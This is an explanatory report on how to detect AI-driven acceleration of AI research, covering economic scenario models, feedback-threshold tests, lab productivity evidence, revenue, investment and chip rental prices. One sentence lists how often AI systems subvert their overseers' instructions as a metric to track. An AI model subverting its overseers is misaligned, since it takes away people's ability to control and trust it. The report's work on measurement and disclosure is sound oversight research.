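Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, take a different approach. Their paper, which Anthropic's institute published in September, works out what would follow by 2030 from three sets of assumptions and gives no probabilities for any of them. At its centre is a simple multiplication, similar to the one behind Acemoglu's estimate:

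TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain on each use

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a 57 per cent gain in productivity.) Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result far more uncertain than any one of them. Each of the last three inputs is 2.5 to 3 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as high.

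GDP rises by more than TFP because automation also makes investing in more machines profitable. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for work, mostly in other occupations, and may take a long time to find it. The wages of those who remain adjust slowly.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
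|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
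| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage of people with jobs is 9.7 per cent higher than it would be without AI. But fewer people have jobs, so total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher, while the income of capital owners is 81 per cent higher.

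Some forecasts are also closer to each other than they look. The substantial scenario's 5.4 per cent is growth in the final year alone. Its average growth over 2025 to 2029, the measure used in the survey, is about 3.6 per cent, close to the 3.3 per cent that economists expect if AI progress is rapid. But AI does only 12 per cent of the economy's work in this scenario, so economists who expect similar growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks must be assuming that companies would use very little of what it could do.

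Forecasts of wages and returns depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Under the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI, average wages end up 9.2 per cent lower than without AI and capital earns 10.3 per cent a year if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns. Under the same assumptions, wages end up 30.1 per cent higher than without AI if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return of 6.5 per cent. Korinek and colleagues chose a response between these two, and acknowledge that it is not a measurement.

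How quickly pay adjusts is almost as important for office workers, so two forecasters who agree about AI could still make opposite predictions about wages. If office workers' pay adjusts immediately, it falls to 42 per cent below its path without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, it ends up 2.8 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of them are unemployed.

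The model can also turn opinions into forecasts. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. The median forecast implied by their answers puts GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the forecasts ranges from 3 to 19 per cent. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time.

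The economic effects could be larger than in the extreme scenario, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and any feedback from research to automation. Even in that scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. Recursive self-improvement enters only through a productivity gain that the modeller chooses, so the model cannot show whether an explosion would happen. The results could also be too optimistic, because the model leaves out any slump in demand.

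All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 per cent of tasks and did about a tenth of that work. They hardly diverge until after 2027, so researchers cannot yet tell from GDP or unemployment which is closest to reality. The assumptions about what AI can do, how much people use it and how much it helps are easier to check, because researchers can try to measure these things now.

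## Which measures inside AI companies would show an acceleration first?

Self-improving AI would speed up research at a few companies before it changed anything that statisticians measure. The most explicit way to check for this is a test by Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply three elasticities. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

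The feedback from better algorithms to further improvements depends on the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, the r in the earlier estimates, which is roughly the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second measures how much research effort AI adds as it becomes more capable, and the third measures how much more capable it becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is 0.8, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent, and the effect dies away. If it is 1.2, each improvement is larger than the one before.

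### Fifteen per cent needed, 9 per cent observed

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In past models, each doubling of training compute went with a gain of about 4.5 points, which makes the last elasticity 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

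The product then exceeds one if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points implies compound growth of 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The product of the three numbers is 0.56.

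The verdict depends heavily on the return to research:

| Return to research | Gain needed per point | Speed-up needed over 16 points | Product if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 60-fold | 0.34 |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold | 0.84 |
| 1.89 | 8% | 3.7-fold | 1.06 |

(The percentages are differences in logarithms, so they compound to slightly more than ordinary percentages of the same size.) The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, under which the reported fourfold speed-up is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff should conclude that such an acceleration has already begun.

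Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only how fast people work, and research needs computers too. If labour has a weight of 55 per cent in research, four times as much labour produces only 2.1 times as much research effort, which is less than 5 per cent per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8.

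But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first 12 points doubled research speed and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, although the last four points added 17 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has probably been rising, because better coding agents help AI research much more than better chatbots did. A figure for the latest one or two models would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the average.

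### What the test needs and what companies publish

| Figure | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year for pretraining; 3.5-fold or 10-fold for all of training | Computing power used to train models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total staff up 2- to 3-fold a year | Researchers and engineers counted separately |
| Computing power for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Its share of all research spending, year by year |
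| Computing power for running AI researchers | Almost none | Its share of research spending, and its growth |
| Effect of AI on productivity | Surveys reporting 1.4-fold to 4-fold gains | Controlled trials comparing successive models |

The range in the first row is wide enough to change the answer. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is 2.1, and a gain of 9 per cent for each point passes the test by a wide margin.

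Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a better algorithm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this pattern continues, AI could speed up progress more by collecting and filtering data than by inventing new designs. However, the models were tiny, and some improvements work only at a large scale.

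This dependence on scale also complicates measurement. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. Someone who credits the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain will overestimate how much progress AI researchers can make with a fixed stock of computers. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, when the scale has hardly changed, so their own figures exaggerate very little. Companies could show whether this is right by publishing those comparisons.

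The most useful missing figure may be the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. A company that spends well will put more money into whatever contributes more, so this share gives an estimate of the middle number in the test without asking anyone how productive they feel. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share by the value of having better AI researchers instead of more of them. They estimate from older studies that one extra point on the index is worth the same as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers.

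With the higher value and a return to research of one, the test requires AI researchers to account for 51 per cent of research spending. With the lower value, even 100 per cent would fall just short. These older studies covered different tasks and earlier models, so the 51 per cent figure is very rough, but a rise in the share from 5 to 40 per cent would still be hard to dismiss.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for "internal coding inference", meaning running models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The reported growth does not show whether it ended at 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent.

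Such growth also lowers the return to research unless algorithms improved faster too. If AI researchers accounted for an average of a tenth of research spending in those six months, total research effort grew nearly twice as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and without faster algorithmic improvement the return falls to about 0.55. The growth is therefore evidence that AI has become much more useful to researchers, but also that the extra effort is producing less progress until better algorithms follow.

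Controlled trials would measure productivity more directly. A company could randomly assign some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve. It could also vary the teams' computing power to find out whether researchers or computers are the bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from past data. That would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

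### How much research does AI do?

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than its competitors have. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but a company would hardly have assigned anyone to it for that long.

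More code still raises a researcher's output. If code has a weight of one third in that output, eight times as much code doubles it. In a July post that METR's *Notes* summarises, Thomas Kwa similarly argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

The fourfold speed-up comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of this. In a controlled trial in 2025, AI slowed experienced software developers down, although they thought it had made them faster. That trial used much weaker models, so it is better evidence about the reliability of surveys than about AI's effect on productivity in 2026.

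Tests on fixed tasks avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

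A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. The improvement is informative, but the levels mean little, because the test used only cases where the researcher had chosen poorly.

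Together, these results are strong evidence that AI can do research work that has a clear measure of success, but weaker evidence about other research work. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks in AI research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Is Anthropic's research really faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal evidence. According to AP (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself.

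Readers cannot check how METR reached these numbers, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Even if research did become twice as fast, AI may deserve less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

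software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed. If computing power grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also attributes less than half to AI.

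The test depends on this distinction because it holds the number of computers fixed. The extra computers may still result indirectly from better AI, but then they are part of the slower economic feedback loop.

Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, but this may also be because the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than because AI systems were doing research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time when companies started training models to reason step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. If AI systems doing research had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we would expect the best models to be improving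 four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

This is a strong objection to treating the index as evidence of feedback, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's staff produce so much more code. AI could be making them much faster while the effect on finished models is still small.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was more impressed by the evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there was a substantial slowdown. Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast is an interpretation of this kind of evidence rather than an additional measurement.

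### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use loss as a common measure of progress.

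Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest the decline should have slowed instead, because each further increase in computing power usually reduces loss by less than the last.

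The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues could not have captured this because it uses older data. But loss depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the computing power used for training, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose loss falls by 0.02 whenever that product doubles. The old rate then corresponds to about one doubling a year and the new rate to about eight. If OpenAI used 16 times as much computing power, that alone would account for four of the eight doublings.

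gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that something like this happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its model Spud, which appeared at about the time of the break in the trend, combined two years of research, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied the improvements that people had found in the meantime, and then ran several larger training runs on computers it had not been able to use fully before.

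This seems the more likely explanation for most of the change, because a break within a month or two fits the end of a technical problem better than feedback that strengthens gradually. AI may still have helped to solve the problem or find the improvements. Gains from a backlog would eventually run out, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without a similar surge in computing power, feedback will be much harder to rule out. Publishing the computing power used for each of the 13 models would help distinguish the two explanations sooner.

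Loss can also miss an acceleration entirely because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are points on the Epoch index, as they appear to be, the difference is as large as the gain from using about 30 times more computing power for pretraining.

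Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a given level of loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best score overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Loss therefore missed about half of the progress. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. It describes loss as a valuable research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit on AI development. If companies agreed to such a limit, they would have an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make loss a worse measure of progress.

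### Bursts that fade

One cause of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe is that AI may be able to improve only part of the training process. If training consists of two 50-hour steps and AI makes one of them ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold improvement to the same step reduces the total only to 50.5 hours. The feedback could therefore be above the threshold during the first improvement and far below it during the second.

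Some components can also be sped up only so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI researchers are likely to start with such components, because the results are easy to check. A new model design takes longer to judge, since some designs' advantages appear only in a large and expensive training run. Anthropic's 52-fold result comes from work that is easy to check, so it is not evidence that AI could speed up all of AI research as much.

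In any total figure, a burst in progress looks the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. Companies could tell them apart by recording which parts of the training process improved and how much AI contributed to each. If all the AI-assisted gains come from faster programs, a slowdown is probably near. Evidence that AI was also finding better designs and ways to learn from less data would be much more significant. A burst could still matter a great deal, because the algorithms remain better after the acceleration ends.

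### Passing the threshold unnoticed

The opposite mistake is also possible. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback using a reproduction number, similar to the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research, and χ is the fraction of this potential gain that reaches the next system. The rest is lost, for example because nobody has time to review the code that AI writes. σ measures how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves. If R is above one, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. This condition is closely related to the test by Cunningham and colleagues.

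Just above the threshold, this growth is very slow. Suppose research would become about 40 per cent less productive each year without any feedback, and improvements take six months to feed back into research. The effect of an extra improvement then takes about 18 years to double if R is 1.1, and two years if R is 2. An AI company could therefore pass the threshold without anyone noticing a change in the pace of progress.

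Fast progress is equally unreliable evidence that R is above one. A company that triples its computing power will advance faster, but in Burtsev's basic model R stays the same. In one of the simulations, feedback that never reaches the threshold still shortens the time to human-level AI by almost three years, from 24 years to 21. In another, AI reaches human level after only 13 years, although R rises only slightly above one and falls back below it well before then. These dates depend on values that Burtsev chose for illustration, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. But the simulations do show that the slope of a capability index cannot replace measurements of the feedback itself.

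Ord's generation time, the interval between finding an improvement and using it in the next round of research, also limits how fast improvements can compound. With R at 2 and an interval of six months, the effect of an improvement cannot double faster than every six months, however many AI researchers a company runs. If companies shortened the interval to six weeks, the effect could double as often as every six weeks. The interval is easy to record, and a rapid fall in it would be an early warning even if capabilities were still growing at their usual rate.

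Measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose R is 0.7 within each of three companies, and each also gains 0.2 from each of the other two through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. R for the whole group is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1. All three could truthfully report that they were below the threshold while the industry was above it.

### The case for disclosure

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before they sell them, so they could automate much of AI research without outsiders knowing. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures to regulators and independent auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers. They say current reporting rules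 either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to report. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among the paper's co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to comply.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes further metrics, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert their overseers' instructions. Researchers' time could be a particularly early indicator. If they stop writing code and spend most of the day checking code written by AI, human review is becoming the bottleneck, and χ may fall even as the models improve.

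AI companies have begun to publish voluntary reports, but these are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic reports that AI did 26 per cent of the work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, while OpenAI reports its hundredfold increase without giving the underlying levels. Each company also decides for itself what counts as research.

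The main drawback of disclosure is the loss of secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is serious and not only commercial, since Burtsev's model implies that sharing improvements can push a whole industry over the threshold. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss data would help competitors judge the company's position, but considered common safety measures more urgent.

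Publishing most of the figures that the test requires would give away much less than publishing a new algorithm. For example, a competitor could copy little from knowing that a company spends 30 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers. For more sensitive figures, such as the efficiency of the latest algorithms, auditors could see the data and publish only their estimate of whether the product of the three numbers is above one.

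## What can AI revenue, investment and computing prices reveal?

AI companies can hide their research figures more easily than their revenue and spending, because they buy chips and electricity from other companies, and publicly traded ones have to publish accounts. Revenue and spending matter because they are part of the economic feedback loop, in which companies use the money they earn from better AI to pay for the computing power to build still better AI.

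Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in their model can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, so the loop can run within one company. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and spends half of it on computing power. If doubling its computing power leads to models that earn twice as much, the company can afford to double its computing power again, and so on. If revenue triples instead, growth speeds up with each round, and if revenue rises by only half, growth fades. Ten billion dollars is about 0.03 per cent of US GDP, so several rounds could pass before the growth was visible in national statistics.

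This economic loop could speed up even if AI did no research, because customers' spending would pay for the extra chips. Fast growth in revenue and investment is therefore direct evidence about the loop but only indirect evidence that AI is improving itself.

Different figures measure the links in the chain:

- **From better models to money:** the revenue of AI companies and the funds they raise from investors.
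- **From money to machines:** capital spending, installed chips, electricity contracts and data-centre construction.
- **From machines to valuable work:** the rent on chips, and how many of them are in use.
- **From machines to better models:** the share of its computing power that a company keeps for research.

### Revenue

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It grew at an annual rate of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. Even if it only tripled each year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

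Revenue growth has already slowed at Anthropic, which published its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion between July and September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent. Four quarters at that rate would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold, the pace at which the two companies grew in 2025.

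The slowdown within the quarter may have been sharper. You and Bye mention reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. That leaves an average of $5.8 billion a month for August and September, only 7 per cent more. But the July figure is unofficial, so this is only weak evidence.

Revenue can also grow for years after AI stops improving, because many potential customers have not started using it. You and Bye think that the 2026 surge could be a temporary burst that began when coding agents became good enough in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue followed this pattern after the launch of ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. In a real acceleration, new bursts should start before the previous ones have faded. Data on existing customers' spending would also help, because new customers may just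 be adopting AI late. If the same thousand companies double their spending within weeks of a new model's release, the new model is probably more useful to them.

When prices fall, revenue understates the growth in AI use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or 5 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue. If competition became much fiercer, AI could do far more work for customers while AI companies' revenue hardly rose. Revenue is also not directly comparable between companies, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue but OpenAI counts only its own share.

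### Chips, power and buildings

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, which is about 2.2 per cent of US GDP based on Citadel Securities' February estimate. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would be roughly 3 per cent.

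These shares overstate investment in American AI. Some of the data centres are abroad, and about a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter was outside its cloud business. Part of the increase in spending may also reflect higher prices rather than more machines, because demand for computing power raised the price of components such as memory chips.

Counting the chips is therefore better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite faster growth in computing power, at 3.3-fold a year. Neither growth rate would necessarily jump at the start of an acceleration, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Extra demand would at first mostly make existing chips more expensive.

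A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total if it takes chips from other users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. But a company that starts with an eighth of the total can double its share only three times before it has everything, and after that its computing power can grow only as fast as the total.

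Contracts for electricity and buildings show what companies expect several years ahead. 22V Research (2026) adds up Anthropic's deals and finds that they grow from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. That capacity slightly less than doubles each year, although computing power will grow faster because better chips do more with each gigawatt. Anthropic's spending on computing power has been rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so Anthropic either expects its growth to slow or will need many more contracts.

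A signed contract is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the customer may not need the capacity when it arrives. Meta, for example, will not start leasing two large data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. A better indicator is how quickly companies use new capacity once it is ready. In an acceleration, they should fill new buildings immediately and pay extra to get electricity sooner. Lower capital spending would not prove that there is no acceleration. Microsoft, for instance, cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

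### The rent on an old chip

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour, and the rent on an old model is one of the most useful signals available. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. Suppose an old chip rents for $4 an hour, and then a new chip that does twice as much work becomes available for the same $4. Nobody will pay more than $2 for the old one. But if the work becomes three times as valuable, the new chip can rent for $12 and the old one for $6. A steady or rising rent on an ageing chip therefore suggests that the value of AI work is growing faster than the supply of computing power.

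The price of a one-year rental contract for an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose in early 2026 and was up about 40 per cent by March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Demand for Anthropic's coding tools was one reason. Another was that AI companies had raised a lot of money from investors and were spending it on chips, which would raise rental prices even if customers never paid for the resulting products.

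The autumn figures on computing prices conflict. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rents rose in the week to 28 November for the H100 and two newer Nvidia chips, including the B200, but fell for the more expensive B300. The B300 cost 27 per cent more to rent than the B200 at the start of that week and 14 per cent more at the end. The chips themselves did not change in that time, so much of the movement is probably noise.

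The level of rents is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29 per cent higher. Switching from one measure to the other partway through a chart could therefore falsely suggest a boom or a glut.

Even an accurately measured fall in chip rents can have several causes. If rents drop by 20 per cent while the number of chips in use rises 2.5-fold, total spending on rent doubles, which does not suggest weak demand. Export controls can lower rents by preventing foreign companies from renting. Better algorithms can raise or lower rents. If each job needs half as much computing power, customers who want three times as many jobs need 50 per cent more chips, while those who want only 1.5 times as many need 25 per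 cent fewer. A glut that left many chips idle would be much stronger evidence against a boom in demand than lower rents alone.

Anthropic says that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. Some discount for a long commitment is normal because the owner no longer risks having an empty data centre. But a large gap also suggests that owners expect the shortage to ease. If they expected AI labour to become far more valuable, they would not rent out chips cheaply for five years, so long contracts should also become expensive in a lasting acceleration.

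### Computing power kept for research

A developer that is short of chips has to choose between selling their output and using them for research. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and customers would pay $9 for what it produces in that time. An hour of research then costs the company $9, made up of $3 for the chip and $6 in lost profit. If the company keeps moving chips to research, it must expect the research to be worth at least $9 an hour. That choice is more convincing evidence of its expectations than an optimistic statement from its chief executive, because the company gives up income to make it.

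Outsiders might notice usage limits, waiting lists or revenue that grows more slowly than the company's stock of chips. Each of these could have another cause, so researchers have to estimate directly how the company divides its chips between uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a database of such estimates for five leading developers.

A developer cannot redirect all the computing power it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Suppose a developer has 40 units in research, 30 serving its own customers and 30 on partners' clouds. Research takes 40 per cent of the total but 57 per cent of what the developer controls. If the partners then double their 30 units to 60, the research share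 of the total falls to 31 per cent, although the developer has not changed its priorities.

Rivalry could also produce a high research share without any acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A company that believes this will give up sales for research even if the research produces little, as long as it fears that others are doing the same.

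### An investment boom or a self-financing loop?

All the signals discussed so far could rise because investors expect an acceleration, whether or not one is happening. In an extreme case, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of its chips. The chip maker's revenue, the AI company's computing power and probably the price of renting chips all rise, but no customer has paid for any AI. Higher chip sales may then persuade other investors to invest too.

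Customers' payments have come close to covering the cost of Anthropic's computing power. In December 2025, its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. That meant spending more than $2 for every dollar it earned. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $1.03 per dollar earned, and excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, it made a profit of 15 cents on each dollar. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Customers, rather than investors, have therefore paid for most of the computing power it has used so far.

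Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion on future computing power, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic's operating expenses rose by 65 per cent in the third quarter, faster than its revenue.

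Lenders have been willing to finance this growth, but not on Anthropic's promises alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which both profit from the deals, take on part of the risk. Cheap loans therefore reflect lenders' confidence in Google's balance sheet as well as in AI.

The large technology companies are closer to the limit of what they can fund from their own cash. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the past year at the four companies in Fitzgerald's figures. In the third quarter it was negative at three of them. The companies have so far paid for most of their data centres themselves, but much of that money comes from advertising, shopping and older software, so Google can finance chips from search advertising for years even if AI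 never pays for itself.

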